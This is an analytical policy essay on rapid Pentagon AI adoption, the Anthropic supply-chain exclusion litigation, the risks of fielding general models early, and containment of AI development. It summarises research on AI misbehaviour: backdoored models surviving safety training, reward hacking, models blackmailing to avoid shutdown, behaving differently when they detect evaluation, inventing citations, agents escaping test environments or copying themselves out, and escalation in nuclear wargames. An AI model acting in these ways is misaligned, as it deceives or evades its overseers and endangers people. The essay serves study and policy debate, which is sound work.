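Many of the rules that slow deployment are the Pentagon's own, so its leaders can lift them without asking Congress. Hegseth told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute and refer other obstacles upwards for immediate decision. His list of obstacles includes authorisations to operate, contracting rules, and test and evaluation. He also asked officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

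Suppose a department instruction requires eight weeks of trials with real operators before a unit may use a new planning tool. A programme manager who wants the tool sooner can ask the board to waive the instruction. If Congress had written the eight weeks into law, the board could not waive them and could only refer the problem elsewhere. Hegseth's memo sets no test for when a waiver is justified, so the board does not have to show that the trials were unnecessary.

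The statutory limit protects some checks better than others. The board cannot remove the authorising official's legal duty to accept a system's cybersecurity risk, but it can waive the department's rules on how officials carry out that duty. Checks on how a general model behaves have less protection wherever they exist only as department policy, so the board has the most power over the evidence that a staged approach would depend on.

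The memo's most quoted idea is that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment. He might mean agreement among offices, as managers often do, since the sentence appears among instructions about cycle times and adoption rates. The technical sense is at least as natural in a memo about AI models, and if he meant that, he has accepted that systems will sometimes behave in ways their users do not intend.

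That may be a sensible trade for a model that drafts supply reports, where an officer can spot the errors and every week of delay wastes staff time. It is much harder to defend for AI agents that help run a battle, and one of the memo's seven priority projects would develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth ranks the two risks the same way for every system, without evidence about any of them. A staged approach would compare the risks separately for each use.

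Trump's June memorandum can look like either a continuation of this policy or a correction to it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption, and plenty in the text supports that. Trump wants the most advanced frontier models available to national security staff "without delay", blames his predecessors for bureaucracy, and rescinds the Biden administration's AI memorandum. The privacy advocacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the new memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

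The other reading starts from the memorandum's section on assurance, which requires agencies to make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test them rigorously. The definitions are demanding, since a robust system must keep up its performance even outside the conditions it was designed for, and a controllable one must let people monitor and correct it. Trump also orders research on these properties, plans for an AI test range, standard testing methods, and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth had listed testing among the obstacles to remove. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes the updated policies and the investment in technical talent.

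The text supports the first reading better. Trump requires both speed and testing but does not say that a model must pass its tests before people use it. In the section on adoption he refers to "rapid experimentation and validation", which suggests that some validation happens through use. Agencies also had the same 120-day deadline for speeding up their buying and for submitting standard testing methods for review, so faster buying could begin before the new methods were in force. The memorandum also does not cancel the 30-day target.

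Still, the assurance duties could gain force later. In its client briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. A clause that made payment depend on passing the government's tests would encourage caution more than anything in the memorandum itself.

When officials can lift rules by their own decision, outsiders at least need to know who decided. The Pentagon has recently made that harder. Its AI office became the Super Intelligence Office because Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, the office's redesigned website lists only its head and his deputy, and spokespersons would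 not confirm who runs Maven. New teams often reorganise, so the missing names may reappear, but Trump's own memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their people use AI.

### Excluding a supplier

Every government may choose its suppliers. American law also lets the defence secretary exclude a company as a "supply chain risk", which goes further because it affects contractors that use the company's products in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth could do this under either of two statutes. The older, Section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar harm from "any person". Before excluding a company under the older law, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably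 available, and notify Congress.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude or face exclusion. Amodei refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within days, agencies with little connection to warfare, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, began cutting off Claude.

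Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and said "I think we are very close here". That message is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage American weapons, although negotiators sometimes threaten and bargain at once.

Michael argued in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the company had grown hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Supporters of the Pentagon make a broader argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank close to Trump, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that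 missions depend on. Anthropic replied that it could not disable Claude because it had no access to it after delivery, and that the government was punishing the company for its public views.

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges to each statute go to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair hearing, and read Section 3252 too broadly. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers, but not that it could order private companies to boycott Anthropic.

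The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two to one on 25 September. The majority held that the phrase "any person" covers a supplier with no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It also held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists evidence that the majority accepted, including one occasion when Claude did not answer researchers at a government agency. The California court had examined what appears to be the same episode, in which researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the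 problem.

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, but the judges also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority in Washington thought the government was responding to the refusal of a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have required malicious intent under the 2018 law as well.

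The majority's reasoning could affect how developers train their models. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a cautious developer might train a model to stop and ask when it is unsure of an order. If a tendency to decline can make a model a supply chain risk, a company that wants military business has a reason to remove that tendency. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use a law aimed at hostile suppliers against domestic ones whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

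At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These worries about unpredictability apply equally to the models that replaced Claude and, if taken seriously, are reasons to go slowly with every general system, whoever supplies it.

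The dispute was still open as winter began. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts, and Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures.

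The Pentagon gave itself until 30 September to finish removing Anthropic's products. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker, but this statement did not rule out other uses. Other parts of the government still wanted the company's technology. By April the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, and on 1 December the company opened a newer version to vetted cybersecurity teams across the public sector, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported.

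Exclusion did not change Anthropic's mind. The company gave up the business, warned in court of lost contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and still went public at a very high valuation. A smaller firm might not have survived. Exclusion did clear the way for suppliers that would accept the Pentagon's terms, which may be enough for a government in a hurry. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form than its wording suggests. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms, but it could replace the company within about six months.

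Trump's June memorandum extends the threat to other companies. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with any company, including a subcontractor, that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for operational needs, testing and similar purposes, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The policies cover assurance as well as speed, so an agency could in principle drop a company that kept delivering unreliable systems, though the only prominent exclusion so far has been of a company that wanted more restrictions.

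### Compulsion by law

At the February meeting Hegseth also mentioned a harsher alternative. He might declare Anthropic essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets presidents require companies to give government orders priority. Lin pointed out that this fits badly with the course Hegseth took, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

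Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the law would have allowed it. Ordering a company to supply an existing product on terms it has never offered to anyone is a larger demand than putting the government first in the queue for it. Ordering the company to retrain a model so that it no longer declines certain tasks would be a larger demand still.

The government did use a milder kind of compulsion. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months after its exclusion, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Amodei had already offered to help with the transition, so the threat may have changed little.

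Compelling Anthropic would also have gained the Pentagon less than it seems. The military already had working copies of Claude, and Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. An order could have removed the legal obstacle to such a use, but the model would still not have been reliable enough for it. For later models, the government would have needed Anthropic's engineers, who know best where a model fails. People working under an order may be less forthcoming about failures than people who chose the work.

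The greater danger to contained development is an order to hand over a model that is still in isolated testing. The 30-day criterion does not cover such a model, because the period begins only at public release, and a waiver board can lift only the government's own rules. Pre-release testing under Trump's executive order of June 2026 is voluntary. If the Defense Production Act or a future law allowed the government to demand an unreleased model, a developer could keep its promise to isolate the model only until the government used that power.

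## What can go wrong when a capable general system is fielded early

The third premise is that fielding a general system before anyone knows much about how it behaves risks a failure severe and likely enough to outweigh the benefit of using it some months earlier. Only the risk that waiting would remove counts here. Suppose a system has a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster in its first year of military use, and six more months of testing would lower that to 1 per cent. A ministry should then weigh six months of earlier use against 2 percentage points of risk. If more testing could not find the fault, the risk would stay at 3 per cent and the delay would have no benefit.

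Nobody has figures like these for a real system, so the case for the premise rests on how general systems can fail, on whether their users would notice in time, and on experiments with recent models.

### Three ways a planning assistant can fail

Suppose the headquarters of an army corps uses a general-purpose AI model to help plan a campaign. The model reads intelligence reports, supply tables and maps, and proposes ways to get three brigades across a river. It may be unreliable and make mistakes. An enemy may compromise it by manipulating it or stealing from it. Or it may be misaligned and pursue something its users did not intend.

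An unreliable assistant might route 60-tonne tanks over a bridge that can carry 40 tonnes. The commander would see an ordinary staff error, and the engineer who checks bridges would probably catch it. Such mistakes are frequent and varied, so the staff soon learn where to check. Faults that appear only in rare conditions are more dangerous. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security, gives the example of the Patriot air-defence missile. In 1991 a timing error in its software let a Scud missile through at Dhahran, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three service members. Engineers can trace a fault in conventional software through its written rules, but a large neural network's behaviour comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers. They may know that the assistant makes a certain mistake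 and still be unable to find the cause.

An enemy could compromise a planning assistant by planting false reports in the material it reads, so that it keeps steering brigades away from a weakly defended crossing. Each plan would look competent, and the commander would put the poor results down to bad luck. Staff could catch this by comparing the assistant's account of the battlefield with sources it doesn't use. Theft is harder to notice because the plans are as good as before, but the enemy knows them in advance. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts only when a particular trigger appears, may be the hardest to find. When Anthropic researchers deliberately built models with backdoors in 2024, the models passed standard safety evaluations and the backdoors survived further safety training.

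Misalignment can cause harm without any enemy action. A developer might train a planning assistant on staff exercises in which officers give lower scores to plans that admit serious doubts. The assistant may then learn to leave doubts out. This does no harm in the exercises, because no brigade actually runs out of fuel. In a war, a commander could approve a polished plan that omits doubts about fuel, and discover the shortage only after the brigade has crossed a river.

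CNAS describes two simple laboratory cases. In one, people trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, and they judged its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. This is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. In the other, an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right.

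After a failed crossing, the commander may be unable to tell which of these failures caused it, but the remedies differ. A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes about bridges, but it may make misalignment worse, because a better planner is better at pursuing the wrong aim. A misaligned system is also more likely, according to CNAS, to keep pushing in the same direction and to resist correction, so its errors add up.

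Everyday use will still reveal some misalignment. OpenAI found from GPT-5's written reasoning that the model sometimes knowingly invented facts and citations. A staff officer who looks up an invented citation will find that it doesn't exist. Everyday use is much less likely to reveal a wrong aim if the model gives right answers until conditions change.

### Why military work makes alignment harder

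CNAS suspects that misalignment is more likely in military and intelligence work than elsewhere. One reason is that developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work often requires secrecy, deception and force. The planning assistant must help mislead the enemy about the crossing without ever misleading the commander about the fuel. It must also answer one officer's question but refuse the same question from an officer who lacks clearance. Whether an action is right depends on who authorised it, which is harder to teach than a general habit of honesty. Developers have begun to write specifications that rank the people a model should obey and set the limits it should keep, but the model must still apply them correctly in situations they don't describe.

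War also produces situations unlike those in training, and the enemy tries to produce more of them. An aim that matched the intended one in every exercise may diverge from it in these situations. CNAS adds that training data contains many stories about military AI turning on its operators, and there is some evidence that examples of AI misbehaviour in training data make models misbehave.

These arguments are not based on measurements, and CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether military settings change how models behave. The point about authorised deception is the most convincing, because the job itself creates a conflict between honesty and secrecy. The point about fiction is the most speculative.

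The direct evidence comes from civilian tests of models released in 2025 or earlier. In one experiment, Anthropic gave leading models access to a fictional company's email. The models learned that they were about to be shut down and that an executive was having an affair, and they regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and the researchers agreed that a model in real use would seldom meet so many cues pointing the same way. CNAS agrees but argues that failure in a contrived test still limits what a developer can promise about ordinary use. That seems right, although we can infer little from such a failure about how often anything similar would happen at a military headquarters.

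A more practical worry is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

CNAS links such behaviour to a change in training. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and so strengthens any method that earns the reward, including cheating. Models that learned to cheat in one setting have then shown more deception and sabotage in others. However, later OpenAI and Anthropic models were both more capable and less prone to misbehave than some earlier ones. More capable models therefore do not have to be less aligned, and waiting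 a few months could sometimes bring a model that is better in both respects.

CNAS calls the Pentagon's urgency appropriate and does not recommend waiting, but it wants the government to become a more demanding customer. It recommends that agencies consider alignment separately from reliability when they buy, test and deploy a model, and that they hire people who understand alignment. It also recommends building test environments that closely imitate real military systems, partly so that models cannot easily recognise a test. Red teams should assume that the model is working against its operators, use whatever access it would have, and check whether the controls stop them.

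CNAS also recommends that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one flawed model doesn't affect everything and one model can check another. It wants independent evaluators, public money for alignment research, and ways for developers to prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets. It warns officials against penalising a developer because its model's written reasoning reveals bad intentions, since the developer might then train the model to hide them.

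These recommendations don't imply permanent delay, because every new model can go through a realistic test environment once one exists. Until then, a model fielded within 30 days of release reaches its users without the tests that CNAS considers necessary.

### What simulated crises show

Experiments with simulated crises come closest to testing military judgement. In an early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Leaving the nations' goals out of the instructions significantly reduced violent actions by GPT-3.5, but none of the changes tested had a significant effect on GPT-4.

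*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which the Council on Foreign Relations cites against such results, found that simple changes reduce escalation. It tested one small model without safety training, chosen because it was likely to escalate, in a 14-day game with 27 possible actions. The finding is encouraging but needs repeating with other models. The Council also worries that exaggerated alarm will stall useful adoption and favour less scrupulous competitors. That would be a real loss if the only evidence for alarm came from old models.

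Studies from 2026 used newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, each given to every model five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

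The inconsistency is more troubling for a planning staff. The five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows considerable randomness. A military user could get steadier answers by choosing a stricter setting, but they would not necessarily be better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

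Models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising some countries than others, in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference bias, because it may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

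Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it restrained. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of the scenario may explain part of the change.

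In his most alarming result, players reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only one was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulates accidents raised that choice to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 took part in both nuclear studies, with very different results. Part of the gap arises because each of Payne's games contained many decisions, about 31 counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance would have to be about 9 per cent per decision. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the set-up. The models faced an opponent who hit back, had a contest to win and sometimes a deadline, and some played a leader whom the instructions described as unpredictable. How often a model recommends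 nuclear use depends on the setting, so neither study gives a general rate for GPT-5.2.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how much models' answers change when they are told they are being tested. He asked 20 current models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. He set five facts about the war, such as its chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to low or high, giving 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, then ten more times with an opening sentence telling it that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence added, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score went down.

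The models' apparent reasons also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support; the weight they gave civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin does not claim that any model was deceiving him, and real evaluators rarely announce their purpose so bluntly. But an official who relied on the answers given with the sentence would have badly misjudged how the models answered without it.

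Simulations like these can show that a behaviour is possible and that small changes in circumstances bring it out, but not how often a fielded system will behave that way. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing a fielded system separately because it will have its own instructions, documents and software. They collected no answers from human experts, so their study can't show whether officers would have been steadier. They cite a separate wargame about the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

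The experiments weaken the claim, for recent models as well as old ones, that a good result in one test makes a general system safe for crisis planning. They don't justify barring a model from work on supply tables.

### Whether people would catch the failures

Most current military uses of language models are analytical, and people make the final decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model that only gives advice cannot fire a weapon, so each of the failures above can do harm only if a person relies on the model's output.

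However, analysis can be very close to the use of force. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike plans, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University point out in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that such systems select the information and options that reach commanders. In the river example, the commander freely chooses among three crossings but never learns of a fourth.

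Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone than 702 members of the public to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This supports the view that trained officers can be a real check on bad advice from such a system.

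The evidence is limited, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were volunteers answering a short survey and were not under fire. Identifying a target is also easier to check than a campaign plan, which may have no single right answer. Earlier research they cite found that people make more errors of over-reliance when a system is nearly always right. Users stay alert when an assistant often makes mistakes about bridges, but they may become less alert as it improves, before anyone has established that its aims are sound.

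People can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. The Federation of American Scientists describes a more recent programme in which test pilots often took control from an air-combat AI too soon because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Indiscriminate alarm about AI could therefore cause deaths as well as reduce adoption. Users need to know what a system does well and what it does badly, and they are least likely to know this when the system is new.

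The restriction to analysis may not last either. CNAS expects growing pressure to relax limits on access and authority, because intelligence models become more useful with more data, and planning models with a connection to command systems. Foreign Policy expects armed forces to adopt AI agents, which take actions themselves, over the next few years. An army that approves a system as an adviser should ask what evidence it will require before letting the system do more.

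### What use reveals

Fielding a system can reveal faults that laboratory testing misses, because real users ask questions that no tester imagined and real enemies behave differently from simulated ones. The Federation of American Scientists wants testing to continue after deployment, partly because a model's performance can decline as conditions move away from its training data. Evaluation awareness makes the case for continued testing considerably stronger, because if models behave differently when they recognise a test, some of their behaviour may appear only in real work.

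The chance of finding a fault through use depends on how often people use the system and whether they can recognise a failure. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 uses. An office chatbot with a million users will pass that number within hours. A campaign planner that produces 50 plans has about a 5 per cent chance of showing the fault. Even if the fault appears, the staff may blame a failed crossing on the weather or the enemy, because nobody can rerun the campaign without the planner to check.

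The harm done before a fault is discovered also varies. A clerk who finds an invented citation loses ten minutes, but the Patriot's timing fault became apparent because a missile got through. Learning from use is a good argument for fielding general models where mistakes are frequent, visible and minor, and where somebody records them. That makes it a poor argument for starting with campaign planning, where mistakes kill people and the lessons come slowly.

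### Why early fielding is hard to undo

To learn from its mistakes, an army must also be able to withdraw a system that turns out badly. Withdrawing it becomes harder with time, even if the contract allows it.

When a system fielded early fails, the people who used to do its work may be gone. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven targeting system performed about as well with only 20 people as a targeting cell in the Iraq war had with more than 2,000. Maven combines several specialised tools, so the figures are weak evidence about general models, but they show how much labour a successful system can replace. An army that discovers a serious fault in such a system during a war cannot quickly assemble 2,000 trained people to take over.

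People lose skills more slowly than organisations cut posts, and the loss is harder to see. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "enfeeblement" for people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. An officer who has always planned with an assistant may be able to criticise its plans but unable to write one. Senior officers who remember the old method can teach it only until they retire.

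Other systems also come to depend on the assistant. Supply software may act on the plan, and intelligence staff may format their reports for the assistant. Annett and Giordano warn of dependence on the data, models and networks together. Operations also speed up to match the assistant's pace. In the Iran war, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days. If the assistant is withdrawn, the commander has to return to the slower pace against an enemy that has not slowed down.

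Some effects can outlast the system. CNAS is especially concerned about models that help build other models, because a misaligned one could pass on its tendencies through the training data it writes. It also warns that a model might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could not switch it off. CNAS says this was not a pressing concern as recently as 2025, but in 2026 AI agents got out of their test environments.

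The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's models is only a rough guide to how hard it is to withdraw a fielded system. Moving most of the classified work took about six months, with several other suppliers available. Replacing one model with another is easier in one respect than returning to human planners, because users can keep working the same way. Having two suppliers, as CNAS advises, makes a switch faster but helps little if both models have the same fault.

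Dependence takes time to develop, so a small trial is still easy to reverse in its first months. An army can keep the trial reversible by retaining some staff who plan without the assistant and by holding exercises with it switched off. This is expensive, because much of the assistant's benefit was that it reduced the number of people needed. Keeping even a tenth of the old targeting cell would mean employing 200 people alongside the 20 who now do the work.

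## Keeping development isolated

Contained development aims to let developers find a system's faults where those faults can do no damage, so that an army seldom has to withdraw the system later. The fourth premise is that developers can isolate their work well enough to do this, keeping intruders out and the system contained.

### What containment restricts

A developer can restrict physical access to the machines, their network connections, the copies of the model weights, the staff who may use the system, and the tasks they may give it. Most of these restrictions help more against one danger than the other.

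| Restriction | Effect on intruders | Effect on the system's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Keeps out burglars and saboteurs | Almost none, because a model acts through software |
| Network connections | Closes most routes for remote theft | Keeps the model from reaching outside computers |
| Copies of the weights | Leaves fewer places to guard | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself, but does not limit a copy already running |
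| Staff | Screens out spies | Leaves fewer people for the model to mislead, but also fewer to notice odd behaviour |
| Tasks | Almost none | Limits what the model has reason or opportunity to do |

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, want data centres with the servers set back from the walls, because spies can work out what a computer is doing from the signals it gives off. This makes eavesdropping harder but doesn't limit what a model inside the building can do. A sandbox, a virtual computer that limits what a program can access, restrains the model but doesn't stop a disgruntled employee from copying the weights.

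A laboratory that hires only people with security clearances is harder to infiltrate, but it may lose some of those who understand the model best. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a clearance.

A developer still can't treat the two dangers separately, because an intruder could cause a system to behave dangerously long after leaving. A former Israeli intelligence operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American AI weapon with a Chinese or Russian backdoor planted through its training data.

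### Who would run an isolated laboratory, and for what

Harris and Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about a national project to build superintelligence before China does. Most of the officials and specialists they asked doubted that a government could run such fast-moving work day to day, so private companies would do the building. The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, watching security, control of the AI and the chain of command most closely. Investors would pay for capabilities and the government for security and control, which investors have little reason to fund. The data centres would be new and far from cities.

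The plan also covers the system's own actions. A full-time specialist in AI control would report to the project's leaders and have some authority over what the project develops and deploys. The leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve the riskiest training runs. If tests showed that a model was very persuasive, nobody could use it alone. The project would prioritize the narrowest useful tools until its leaders were confident they could control broader ones, an approach close to staged, contained development.

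However, the project would be both a laboratory and a weapons programme, so pressure to deploy its systems would come from within and work against containment. Harris and Harris want it to turn new capabilities quickly into operations against rivals, and they mention that its leaders might loosen containment so that an AI system could support cyberattacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a national project of this kind, mainly because of how rivals would respond. They discuss containment for a different purpose, research in which AI systems develop their own successors without people doing the work. They call such a project "currently ill-advised" but list measures for anyone who attempts it:

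- **Change the model.** Developers would limit its hacking ability, keep it focused on immediate tasks and train it to be honest and to defer to people.
- **Box it in.** The machines would have no outside connection, the model would work in an artificial environment, and it might learn little about its own situation.
- **Monitor it.** Tools would look for signs of deception in the model's internal workings, AI systems would check each other's code, and people would review the results.

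Human review is the final check, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it slows the research to human speed. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which together would do the work of a million people. Even if people can review work ten times as fast as they can produce it, checking everything would take 100,000 reviewers. A project like this would either give up most of its speed or leave most of the checking to other AI systems.

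These measures would suit a company, a government, or a facility that several countries run together, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues say this joint facility has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project. But they hope that once relations between the great powers improve, AI-led research could proceed slowly under multilateral supervision, with an agreement on sharing the benefits. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They think cooperation would require technology for verifying promises, such as tamper-proof monitoring built into chips, and that this technology is years away.

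Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint facility only in passing and don't propose a site or budget. The facility would need different containment from a national project. Scientists from rival countries would be entitled to work there, so screening staff for foreign ties would make little sense. The partners would care most about protecting the model weights, since any country that took a copy home could continue the work alone.

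Other proposals leave ownership with the companies. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) would leave low-risk models unregulated and reserve the strictest rules for high-risk ones. Those models would need data centres audited by the government, vetted staff with continuing security training, and legal protection as state secrets. Arnold would set the thresholds using criteria such as how well a model plans and how independently it makes decisions. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so to be safe they would have to train any model that might prove high-risk in a secure data centre from the start.

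In a 2025 submission to the US government, the think tank IFP proposed zones where companies could quickly build computing sites of at least five gigawatts, with federal help on permits and equipment in return for strong security. IFP's reasoning resembles the model of corner-cutting between rival teams. A company that pays for protection against Chinese state hackers may fall behind one that doesn't, so neither pays. Making security a condition of federal help removes this disadvantage among American companies, but not against foreign competitors.

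### How much security, and how soon

Harris and Harris use security levels from a 2024 RAND report, which are unrelated to the Pentagon's Impact Levels. Security Level 4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state hackers, and Level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. Level 5 requires a completely isolated network, hardware with most communication disabled, regular inspection of devices, and separate storage for the weights. Harris and Harris think a superintelligence project would almost certainly need Level 5.

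One security expert told Harris and Harris that even Level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". Level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings, and a data centre can take well over a year to build. A large gas-fired power station takes five to seven years, or just over two if officials remove the permit and supply problems. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and Harris and Harris think the national project would need significantly more than that every year.

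Hendrycks and colleagues consider protection against the most capable states implausible. Achieving it could take years of extreme focus. Removing the Chinese nationals and others who could not get a clearance would drive talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Building the data centre underground, to protect it from missiles, would take three to five times as long as building a standard one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get at it. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and employees who want to publish the weights.

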